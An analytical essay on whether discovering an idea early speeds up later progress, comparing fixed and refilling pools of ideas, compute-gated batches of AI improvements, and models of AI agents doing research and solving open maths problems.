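A public contest showed both patterns within a few weeks. In spring 2026, OpenAI challenged people to spend under ten minutes training the best language model they could fit into 16 megabytes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses the entries. Early on, entrants improved their scores by storing one important table of numbers at 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit, but this trick largely disappeared when better compression methods arrived. In contrast, mixing the network's predictions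 with simple counts of which characters tend to follow which was associated with better scores even among the 429 strongest entries. Most other techniques showed little or no advantage in that group, but they had not necessarily been replaced. Many were so common among strong entries that there were few entries without them to compare against.

An improvement can add to some earlier ideas and replace others. A new data collection adds to the benefit of a faster kernel, but it replaces the previous data collection. In effect, an AI system has several slots, such as data, architecture, optimiser and kernels. The best idea in each slot replaces the others, and its benefit combines with those from the other slots. An early idea therefore directly improves the system's performance only until a better idea replaces it in its slot.

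When a safety team publishes a training method a year early, the effect depends on whether later methods replace it or work alongside it. If they work alongside it, the fixed-pool results apply. If a better method would have replaced it on the same date anyway, publishing early affects progress only before that date.

That conclusion holds only if the earlier idea did not help researchers find the later one. An obsolete method may still have helped them see where to look for its successor. Kortum left such spillovers out to keep the model simple, and suggested adding them by letting successful research improve the distribution from which later ideas come.

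## Pools that refill as discoveries are made

Discovering an idea that helps people find other ideas removes one item from the pool and adds new ones. Something similar happens in software, where a programmer may introduce a new fault while repairing another, though these additions are unwelcome. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, pointed out that many fault-counting models were "death processes", in which the number of remaining faults can only fall. Kremer generalised them to birth-death processes, in which new faults can also appear, as new ideas do in a refilling pool.

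### Adding successors to the model

Suppose each discovery opens b new ideas on average, and the new ideas are as useful and as easy to find as the original ones. A discovery then takes one idea out of the pool and puts b in, so the pool shrinks by 1 − b. If it starts with N ideas, the average number left after t years is

N × e^(−(1−b)rt),

and the average level is

N × (1 − e^(−(1−b)rt)) / (1 − b).

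When b is 0, these are the formulas for the fixed pool.

Now give the field one idea on the first day. Its level starts at 1, and its pool is smaller by 1 − b. Each idea missing from the pool costs the field (1 − e^(−(1−b)rt)) / (1 − b) discoveries over the next t years, counting the successors it would have had. Multiplying that by the 1 − b missing ideas gives a loss of 1 − e^(−(1−b)rt). The level gap is the original one idea minus this loss:

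e^(−(1−b)rt).

The table uses the same starting pool as before, with 20 ideas and a discovery rate of 0.25.

| New ideas per discovery (b) | Average ceiling | Level after ten years | Discoveries per year by then | Level gap by then | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 0.4 | 8% of an idea | 0.2 years |
| 0.5 | 40 | 29 | 1.4 | 29% | 0.2 years |
| 1 | none | 50 | 5 | 100% | 0.2 years |
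| 1.2 | none | 65 | 8.2 | 165% | 0.2 years |

After ten years, the level gap is about twenty times as large in the bottom row as in the top one, but the time shift is ten weeks in both. As in the fixed pool, the early idea saves only the first wait, which averages 1/(Nr). Everything after that happens in the same way, 0.2 years sooner, however many successors each idea has. The level gap is larger in the bottom row because ideas are found faster there, so a ten-week lead amounts to more ideas.

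If the safety team's training method opened up further methods, AI systems might be noticeably better ten years later than they would otherwise have been. That would not mean the team had brought any particular capability forward by more time than it did at the start.

If each idea leads to b successors on average and b is below 1, a pool of N original ideas has a ceiling of N/(1 − b). Each original idea leads to b successors, those lead to b² more, and the sum 1 + b + b² + … comes to 1/(1 − b). Finding an idea early does not change this ceiling, because researchers would have found that idea and all its successors anyway. Refilling delays the plateau. The field reaches 90 percent of its ceiling after nine years if b is 0, 18 years if it is 0.5, and 92 years if it is 0.9. In each case, finding the idea early brings that date forward by about ten weeks.

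### Most ideas open very little

Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process, and its behaviour changes when b reaches 1. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (2010) describes the change as a general property of growth in which each item branches independently. Below 1, every idea's line of successors dies out. *Re-inventing Willis* adds that at exactly 1 every line still dies out, though some last a very long time. The straight-line growth in the table's third row is an average over many fields, a few of which last long enough to offset those that die out early.

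When the average number of successors is above 1, some lines die out and others continue forever. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, about 69 percent of lines die out, but the chance that all 20 lines die out is only about one in 1,900.

Averages are a poor guide to single ideas when b is close to 1. With a b of 0.9, the mean number of discoveries per idea is ten, counting the idea itself, but the median is two. *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (2013) finds the same pattern in chains of triggered events generally, with extremely rare cases determining the mean. Most early ideas will therefore open a smaller level gap than the formula gives, and a few will open a far larger one.

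*A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) models the exceptions as "seminal" discoveries, which open a new field of research. If 19 of the 20 ideas lead to no others and one leads to ten ordinary ideas, the ceiling is 30.

| | Ordinary idea found at the start | Seminal idea found at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Level gap after 4 years | 0.4 ideas | 4 ideas |
| Level gap after 10 years | 0.1 ideas | 2 ideas |
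| Level gap after 30 years | under 0.001 ideas | 0.04 ideas |
| Level otherwise reached after 10 years | five weeks sooner | two and a half years sooner |
| Ceiling | 30 | 30 |

The constant time shift thus applies to an idea with average prospects. An idea that opens up much more than average, like the seminal one here, gives a growing lead because ten other ideas depend on it. The ceiling still does not move, since somebody would have found the seminal idea after four years on average. *A Quest for Knowledge* notes that questions likely to lead to a seminal discovery are more attractive to work on, so in practice extra competition might shorten that wait and therefore the lead.

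### What would raise the ceiling

An idea that nobody else would have found raises the ceiling, and by more in a refilling pool than in a fixed one, because it adds both itself and all its successors. If b, the average number of new ideas each discovery adds to the pool, is 0.5, the ceiling rises by two ideas on average. If b is 0.9, it rises by ten. If b is 1, there is no ceiling, but the gap between the levels of progress with and without the extra idea keeps growing. With a discovery rate of 0.25 a year, that gap averages 3.5 ideas after ten years and grows by one idea every four years.

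These figures apply only if researchers cannot reach the successors by another route. If a second idea would have led them to the same successors, the ceiling rises only by the value of the first idea.

Evidence that people reach the same idea separately is easier to find than evidence that nobody else would have reached it. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) identified 22 innovative papers that had appeared simultaneously with others and, from citations and co-authorships, judged 19 of them to be independent. But they selected these papers because the innovations were simultaneous, so the result can't show how many ideas only one person would have had. Clancy's estimates imply that it could take decades for a second person to discover a typical academic idea. This would also delay the ideas that build on it, but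 wouldn't change the ceiling if the search goes on long enough. If the search ends on a fixed date, the level gap on that date becomes permanent, as in a fixed pool.

An early choice can also change the ceiling by closing off other lines of work. Suppose a field must commit to one of two designs, and improvements to one are useless for the other. The first design has room for 30 improvements and the second for 50. If an early idea makes the first design work a year before the second, and everyone permanently adopts that design, the ceiling is 30 instead of 50. An early idea that favoured the second design could raise the ceiling from 30 to 50.

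Established researchers may close off alternatives without meaning to. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) cites evidence that after eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators published less, while newcomers entered the field and produced work that was disproportionately likely to be influential. This suggests that a dominant line of work can hold back others but that the others can recover, in which case the early choice delayed them without lowering the level that progress eventually reaches.

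### When a larger pool spreads effort thinner

So far, the discovery rate for each idea has stayed at 0.25 however many ideas are open. That requires research effort to grow in proportion to the pool. If b is 1.2, the pool grows by 65 percent in ten years, so the number of researchers must also grow by 65 percent.

Suppose instead that total effort is fixed and always enough for five discoveries a year. The field then makes discoveries at that pace, whatever b is, until it runs out of ideas.

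| New ideas per discovery (b) | When the pool runs out | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | after 4 years | 20 |
| 0.5 | after 8 years | 40 |
| 1 | never | 50 |
| 1.2 | never | 50 |

These figures are averages with b treated as exact, so they leave out the chance that a pool dies out by bad luck. The level gap from an early idea now stays at exactly one idea until the pool runs out, whether b is low or high. The time shift is 0.2 years throughout, as it was for researchers working through a list.

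Refilling still affects which ideas people find. When b is 1.2, the pool grows from 20 ideas to 30 in ten years, and the discovery rate for each idea falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. An early idea that opens successors therefore slightly delays the other ideas, because some researchers work on the successors instead. The delay is harmless when all ideas are equally useful. It can temporarily lower the level if the new ideas are attractive but minor and the neglected ones are important.

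### Combinations outrun the capacity to test them

In the best-known economic account of refilling, people make new ideas by combining old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties. Each successful cross can become a parent of later ones.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with a field that has 100 ideas and tests every possible pair, of which 1 percent are viable. The field adds the successes to its stock and tests the newly possible pairs. Rounding down each time gives the following figures.

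| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New viable ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

In this field b grows with the stock of ideas. A new idea can pair with every existing idea, and about one pair in a hundred is viable, so b is about 1 at the start of the first round, 6 at the start of the fifth and 176 at the start of the seventh.

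A smaller initial stock of ideas might not sustain growth. By the same arithmetic without rounding, a field that starts with 40 ideas runs out of viable combinations at about 55, one that starts with 50 runs out at about 90, and one that starts with 51 never runs out. A single outside idea can therefore remove the limit if the field is close enough to the threshold. The idea must be one the field would not have reached through its own combinations, since the count already includes those.

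Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their account, people have combined and modified earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this process was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. If so, an early invention could have changed when the takeoff happened, but not whether it did. The model reproduces the broad shape of economic history, but many other explanations also predict a slow start and a sudden rise.

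Weitzman's main claim is that after the takeoff, growth is limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, because there are far more potential ideas than anyone can process. If each test costs $1 million, as the essay supposes, an American economy of $21 trillion could test at most 21 million pairs a year, even if it did nothing else. Round six would take less than a tenth of a year's output. Round seven would take more than seven years' output, and by the end of it there would be vastly more pairs to test.

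Once testing capacity limits progress, adding more possible combinations of ideas doesn't speed up the field. Getting an idea early still saves the tests needed to find it, which average 100 if 1 percent succeed. An economy running 21 million tests a year would finish those in two and a half minutes. The idea matters more if it makes the economy richer or the tests cheaper, since either would allow more testing.

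Testing becomes the limit sooner if people must try a combination to find out that it is bad. In Jones's model, they can sort through the possibilities without effort and save their research for the promising ones. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl study how AI could help by predicting which combinations have the most potential. According to the essay, they doubt that this can keep up with the growing number of combinations in the long run, no matter how good the AI is. With 266 ideas, there are already about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe.

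### Mostly chicken ice cream

Akerlof's question about chicken ice cream is a serious objection to these models, because the explosive growth in the table depends on the viable share staying at 1 percent. If the share halves every time the stock of ideas doubles, each new idea has twice as many partners but each pair is half as likely to be viable, so b stays the same. If the share falls to a quarter of its previous value with each doubling, b halves, and discoveries eventually stop while the number of untested combinations keeps rising. So b can have any value, including zero, even when the number of combinations is vast.

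The share could fall because ideas that are themselves elaborate combinations may be harder to combine, or it could rise because better tools may make the good combinations easier to spot. Weitzman's model can produce a halt, steady growth or infinite growth, depending on which effect is stronger, and we cannot tell from theory alone which to expect.

Patents show that people have kept finding new combinations they consider worth protecting. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, cited by Jones, found that the share of American patents based on a novel combination of technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, found that new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate relative to refinements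 of old ones, even though the introduction of new building blocks had slowed considerably. These findings count against the view that useful combinations have run out. They are weaker evidence about b, because a patent can protect an invention of very little value, and none of these figures measures how many later inventions each invention made possible.

### Novelties can slow while the pool grows

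*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) models the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. In the model, someone draws coloured balls from an urn. Each draw stands for an event, such as the next word in a book or the next song a listener plays, and a colour drawn for the first time is a novelty.

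After every draw, the person puts the ball back with ρ (rho) more of the same colour. These copies represent the tendency to reuse what is familiar. If the colour was a novelty, the person also adds ν (nu) + 1 balls, each of a colour not yet in the urn. These represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened.

If ν is greater than ρ, new colours keep turning up at a steady rate. If ν is less than ρ, the number of different colours after t draws grows roughly as t^(ν/ρ), so new colours become rarer. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the two are equal, the number grows roughly as t divided by its logarithm, which is only slightly slower than a steady rate.

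The urn never runs short of undrawn colours, because each novelty uses up one and adds ν + 1. Novelties become less frequent only because copies of already drawn colours accumulate even faster. In a field that worked this way, a fall in the number of discoveries would look like depletion even though the pool of undiscovered ideas was growing.

Tria and colleagues found such slowing in data on books, online music, Wikipedia and a website where people label bookmarks. Related novelties also clustered more than they did when the researchers shuffled the records. This is indirect evidence that one novelty leads to another, because the records show what people did but not the possibilities each novelty opened. Some of the novelties were new only to the person involved, such as a song a listener had not heard before, and none was a technical invention.

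*Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, Petri and Tria, 2025) fits a version of the urn to seven data sets. For a collection of English books, the estimates were 9 for ν and 19 for ρ, so a reader would eventually need about 4.3 times as much text to meet twice as many different words. For Twitter hashtags, the estimates were 19 and 22, so doubling the number of different hashtags would eventually take about 2.2 times as much data. This version of the model requires ν to be below ρ, so the direct observations of slowing are better evidence than the fitted values, even though ν was below ρ in all seven cases.

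An early novelty has a more lasting effect here than in the model with constant b. For example, an urn might start with 1,000 balls, with ν at 3 and ρ at 6, settings that Santoro and colleagues use in their simulations. If draw 1,000 produces a novelty instead of repeating an old colour, their equation for the average number of novelties gives these results.

| Draw | Chance that it is a novelty | Extra novelties so far | Lead |
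|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38% | 1 | 3 draws |
| 10,000 | 13% | 3 | 23 draws |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 29 | about 2,300 draws |

Although the field slows down, the level gap and the time shift both grow. In the model with constant b, progress depends only on which ideas are open, so a field that is ahead follows the same path sooner. In the urn model, progress also depends on how many draws people have already made. A novelty that arrives early opens its successors before copies of old colours have piled up, so people are more likely to notice those successors.

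Early arrival also affects how often people use an idea. When ν is below ρ, a colour that first comes up at draw 1,000 will later have been drawn about twice as often as one that first comes up at draw 2,000, though both remain available.

### Digging exposes new rock

Karnofsky's mining metaphor suggests a limited amount of ore, but it can also describe a pool that refills. A miner who removes a block of rock exposes the blocks behind it, much as researchers produce questions and tools that others can use. How quickly the exposed rock face grows depends on the shape of the mine. In a single tunnel, each block removed exposes one more, so b is 1 and the face stays the same size. When miners dig outwards in every direction, doubling the total amount of rock removed enlarges the face by about 41 percent in two dimensions and 59 percent in three. The increase approaches 100 percent as the number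 of dimensions rises.

In such a mine, b is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as the mine expands. If the number of miners grows in proportion to the face, the total rock removed grows with the square of time in two dimensions and with the cube of time in three, so growth is unlimited but not explosive.

The metaphor also explains why a growing field can seem exhausted. Centuries-old questions that remain open tend to be hard, because earlier researchers answered the easy ones. Anyone who judges progress by these questions is looking at the oldest part of the rock face and will miss easier rock that has only just been exposed. But Akerlof's objection still applies, because a larger face helps only if there is ore behind it.

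Whether a pool refills can also depend on how broadly the field is defined. According to Works in Progress, progressive rock produces less that is new than it did in the 1970s, while newer genres such as hyperpop have produced a great deal. Crawford makes a similar argument about innovation in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, saying that some areas slow down but people keep discovering others. In Young's model in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, each technology has a limited potential that people explore by using it, so learning can't continue without further invention. In this model, an early improvement to an existing technology draws on a fixed pool, while an early invention opens a new pool, so every improvement in that pool can come sooner.

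## Pools opened by compute or by better researchers

Some ideas can be found only once something outside the research, such as available computing power or the researchers' ability, reaches a certain level. Finding one idea early can then leave the dates of all later discoveries unchanged.

### Batches that open on a timetable

Suppose each tenfold rise in compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, opens a batch of ten equally useful ideas that nobody could have found with less. Compute doubles every six months, so a new batch opens every 20 months. Each open idea takes three months to find on average. Researchers therefore finish a batch in about nine months, then wait eleven months for the next one.

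The table shows what happens if someone finds one idea on the day the first batch opens.

| Event | Average date without the early idea | Average date with it |
|---|---|---|
| First batch opens | day 0 | day 0 |
| Researchers have found five of its ten ideas | day 59 | day 50 |
| Researchers have found all ten | day 267 | day 258 |
| Second batch opens | day 606 | day 606 |
| Researchers have found all ten ideas in the second batch | day 873 | day 873 |

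Within the first batch, the early idea gives researchers a nine-day lead because they skip the first wait, as they do in a fixed pool. But they can't start on the second batch until day 606, so the lead disappears. By then, the level gap has also shrunk to about a thousandth of an idea. Clawback is therefore complete at the first opening after the discovery.

If researchers worked more slowly, they would still have ideas left to find in the first batch when the second opened. The early idea would help them find those slightly sooner, but the second batch would still open on day 606. The final level wouldn't change either, because it depends on how many batches open, which depends on how far compute grows.

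### Does compute open the pool in AI?

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change to AI training whose benefit appears, or grows, only with large amounts of compute. If the benefit is visible at small scale and grows with compute, researchers can discover the improvement on small computers, and extra compute makes it more valuable later. Compute opens the pool only if the benefit is invisible at small scale.

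Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a better design depends on scale by training language models of different sizes. All the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each design, they measured how much compute it took to reach a given accuracy. Most single refinements to the Transformer cut the compute needed by less than half. A Transformer with several of these refinements and one without them improved at almost the same rate as compute rose, so the refinements seem to save about the same fraction of compute at any scale.

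The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as the target got harder. The 7.9-fold saving described earlier was for an easy target, and the saving for a harder one was 29-fold. The trend implies a 77-fold advantage at the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

The other scale-dependent improvement they identify is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 put too little into data, partly because it came from experiments on small models. The "Chinchilla" rule that replaced it in 2022 does about as well as the old rule at the sizes those experiments covered, and better only at larger ones.

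Extending these trends to 2023 levels of compute gives an estimate of where the gains came from.

| Change | Reduction in compute needed at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 figure, the same changes might give only a 20-fold gain.

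But the largest row, the Transformer, is poor evidence that compute opened the pool. Its 7.9-fold advantage, which includes later refinements, was already present at about 10^15 operations, so somebody who had thought of the Transformer could probably have seen that it was better in a very small experiment. More compute made the idea far more valuable, but researchers didn't have to wait for that compute. The Chinchilla rule, which contributed 3.7-fold, fits the batch model much better because its advantage was hard to see until models were large.

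Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has doubts about the numbers. The experiments with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so applying the results to the largest models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Better training data could also explain much of the progress. The group notes that AI systems improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

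*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for the same group's newsletter, sorts past advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances already help small models and may help large ones more. Compute-dependent advances help only at large scale and can do harm at smaller scales. Three compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed by a 165-million-parameter model about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances gave gains of 10- to 50-fold or more and accounted for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical effect.

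That 99 percent depends heavily on how the Transformer is classified. Josephson counts it as compute-dependent, and nearly all the other compute-dependent examples derive from it. But in later experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that it clearly helps in much smaller models than Josephson's. By Josephson's own definition, that makes the Transformer compute-independent, and most of the 99 percent would then be compute-independent too.

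A better example from Josephson is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce, and saw little benefit. It became important once models were large. In effect, researchers found the idea before its pool opened, so finding it early had little value until then.

Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback was similar. It would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, released in 2019, but it became very important for models like GPT-4. If the safety team's method is of this kind, publishing it years early has no more effect on AI's level than publishing it on the day models become large enough to use it.

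Josephson reports an objection to the whole argument, which is that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, so they don't need the largest computers to discover what works on them. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips. This reply seems right, but it also weakens the case for batches with fixed opening dates. If a laboratory can detect a benefit at a hundredth of full scale, it can find the idea years before it trains a model large enough to need it.

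Compute can also set the pace of research without opening a new pool of ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work. One model Tadepalli uses makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles its speed. In such a field, an idea that arrives early spares researchers the experiments they would have run to find it. They can use that compute to look for something else straight away, so later discoveries also come sooner, as they do when researchers work through a list.

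### Ideas that save compute

The timetable in the worked example assumes that researchers can't affect when a batch opens. The main objection is that many AI improvements save compute. If a batch opens once models are good enough, rather than once they have used a certain number of operations, these savings make it open earlier.

An improvement that makes compute g times as effective is equivalent to log₂(g) doublings of compute, so the time shift is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(g).

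| Improvement makes compute go | Compute doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent further | 25 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 2 times as far | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3.7 times as far (the Chinchilla rule at 2023 scale) | 11 months | 23 months | 3.8 years |

The six-month column fits the historical estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If growth has since slowed, the same improvement is equivalent to a longer period of compute growth. If compute stopped growing, such savings would be the only way to open another batch of ideas.

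These figures are upper limits because they assume that nobody else would have found the saving before the batch opened. Suppose each of the ten ideas in the first batch makes compute go 10 percent further. Together they make it go 2.6 times as far, so the second batch opens after about a year instead of 20 months. The early discovery barely changes that date, because there is a 98 percent chance that others would have found the same idea by then. On average, it brings the opening forward by about half a day.

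An idea that nobody else would find for decades brings the next opening forward by the full 25 days, and does the same for every later opening as long as compute keeps doubling every six months. So the objection is strong only for ideas that are hard to find.

Whether an early advance opens a new batch of ideas sooner also depends on what makes those ideas useful. Better data can make a model good enough to benefit from human feedback without making it any larger. But multi-query attention became important because models were large and memory was limited, so an efficiency gain that lets developers get the same quality from a smaller model wouldn't make it important sooner.

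### Recent progress with less growth in compute

Larger training runs may not explain recent progress. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

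Algorithmic progress could include gains from old scale-dependent ideas that become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading it can be to count these gains. A series of increasingly large Transformers with the same modern design appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but gains nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

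This is probably not the main explanation for recent measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare new models with ones only a few months or a year older, so compute has had little time to grow. In Davidson's invented example, a company measures about a threefold gain over a year. Testing both years' algorithms with the earlier year's compute reduces the gain to 2.5-fold, so most of it remains.

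Some of the progress came after the main stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models were almost equally good at predicting text after the main stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results, can produce such gains without a better starting model.

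Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and reinforcement learning also uses it. The evidence counts against the view that a pool opens only when developers pay for larger training runs, but it is compatible with Tadepalli's account, in which compute limits how many ideas researchers can test.

### Robots in an orchard

An idea can also be out of reach for one searcher and easy for another. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) applies this to AI agents that work on research problems by themselves. In the model, improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while robots, which represent the AI agents, pick quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height.

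Suppose the tree has 100 apples, and robots can reach the lowest 40. If people have spent x million dollars searching and robots y million, the number of apples left is

40 × e^(−0.1x − y) + 60 × e^(−0.1x).

The first term covers the low apples, which people and robots can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. The 0.1 means that with a million dollars, people find about a tenth of the remaining apples, low or high. Robots search ten times as fast for the same money, so they find 63 percent of the remaining low apples.

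At first, robots find apples at a rate of 40 per million dollars and people at a rate of 10, so it makes sense to spend everything on robots. The robots' rate falls quickly as the low apples run out. After $1.8 million, they have picked 33 apples, and only seven are left within their reach. Robots and people now both find apples at a rate of about 6.7 per million dollars, and from then on the money is better spent on people.

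The robots have stalled with 67 apples still on the tree. Running them longer or running more of them barely helps. Then somebody releases a taller generation that can reach the lowest 60 of those apples.

| Stage | Money spent | Apples picked | Apples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robots, which reach 40 | $1.8 million | 33 | 67 |
| People | $5 million | 26 | 40 |
| Taller robots, which reach 60 | $1.8 million | 13 | 27 |

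The first robots save about $4 million of human work, and that lead lasts, as it does in a fixed pool of equal ideas.

A single early idea gives a shorter-lived advantage if it is just above the robots' current reach. Suppose a person picks an apple at height 50 a year before the taller robots arrive. Those robots would soon have picked it anyway, so the level gap mostly disappears soon after their release. An apple at height 90 remains an advantage until a person would have found it anyway or a much taller robot is available. Picking either apple early doesn't change when the taller robots arrive, as long as their release doesn't depend on this particular tree.

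But AI agents can work on AI, in which case the apples make the next robots taller. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each generation of robots picks every apple within its reach, and people pick some of those above it. The next generation's height depends on the total picked so far. Whether progress can continue without people depends on how densely the apples grow just above the robots. Each generation gains more than the last only if one extra apple adds enough height to bring more than one new apple within reach, which is the same threshold as in a refilling pool.

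When better AI researchers open up the pool, an idea that a person finds early makes no difference to the next generation of AI if the current generation would have found it in time. It does make a difference if current AI couldn't have found it, because the next generation is then better at research than current AI could have made it alone. If AI agents would have found the safety team's method within the year, finding it early makes no difference to the next generation.

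Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent's contribution to well-studied optimisation problems is equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by roughly 11 percent. The agent therefore found improvements that an expert had missed, although they were mostly adjustments to existing settings.

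The stalls may be hard to see in practice because companies release new agents every few months, people use AI in their own research as well as leaving it to work alone, and a human discovery can open up easy improvements for agents to find. The model leaves out all of these, along with the compute needed for experiments, which could hold back agents of any ability.

### A stock of old problems and a new searcher

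Mathematics is a useful place to see what happens when AI systems start working on an existing pool of problems, because experts have written down many open problems and tried to solve them, some for more than a century. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

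Many of the field's famous problems were still unsolved before 2026 because they were too hard for the people who had tried them. Somebody looking only at the rate of solutions could easily have concluded that nearly all of them were too hard for anyone. The rate of discovery depends as much on the researchers' ability as on the problems in the pool.

The timing also roughly fits the orchard model. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the problems left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to jumping machines that could clear the lowest walls in a mountain range, and expected that the next big advance in models might breach "a few more". In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day.

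Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examine that release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and his coauthors price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than finding exceptions that people had been too busy to look for.

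About nine-tenths of the problems went unsolved, which looks like the stall after the low apples have gone. But ability was not the only limit. One of the strongest results in the release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Cunningham and Shetty's model does not allow for a robot that can reach higher when someone spends more money on it.

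Some of OpenAI's solutions used tools that mathematicians already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a recent paper with a colleague, and found it in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. For those two problems, at least, a key ingredient was already in print, but no one had tried it on them.

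The new results also partly refilled the pool. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function, and the solution to another famous problem, about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two more papers.

The zeta function result also shows how quickly an early idea can be superseded when the searchers are improving this fast. It ruled out zeros in part of the region where there should be none if the Riemann hypothesis is true. On 20 November, about six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models, ruling out zeros in the rest of the region. If a mathematician had proved the October result in 2016, number theory would have been ahead for a decade. From 20 November onwards, mathematicians would have known the same things about the zeros of the zeta function, unless the earlier result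 had also helped someone prove the full hypothesis sooner.

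## Evidence of depletion outside AI

Worked examples assume a pool of known size, but in a real field people have to estimate how much is left from the discoveries made so far. These estimates are most likely to be right where the stock is clearly finite and someone has kept count of the discoveries.

### Elements, mammals and minor planets

In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) studied three such stocks: chemical elements, mammal species and minor planets, most of which are asteroids. Nobody recorded how hard each discovery was, so Arbesman used size as a substitute. Large asteroids and mammals are easier to notice than small ones, but heavy elements are harder to find than light ones because they tend to be rare and unstable. Arbesman averaged the sizes of each year's discoveries and fitted a curve that falls by the same percentage every year.

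| Stock | Measure of ease | Time for ease to halve | Variation the curve explains | Pace of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | average diameter | 28 years | 93% | rising roughly exponentially |
| Mammal species | average weight | 27 years | 31% | about 250 a decade |
| Chemical elements | inverse of atomic weight | 93 years | 35% | about 4 a decade |

Discoveries became harder to make in all three fields, but researchers kept making them. On the fitted curve, the typical size of newly discovered minor planets fell about 170-fold between 1802 and 2008, yet astronomers were finding more of them than ever because they searched harder and had better telescopes. A finite stock can therefore lose nearly all its easy items without the number of discoveries falling.

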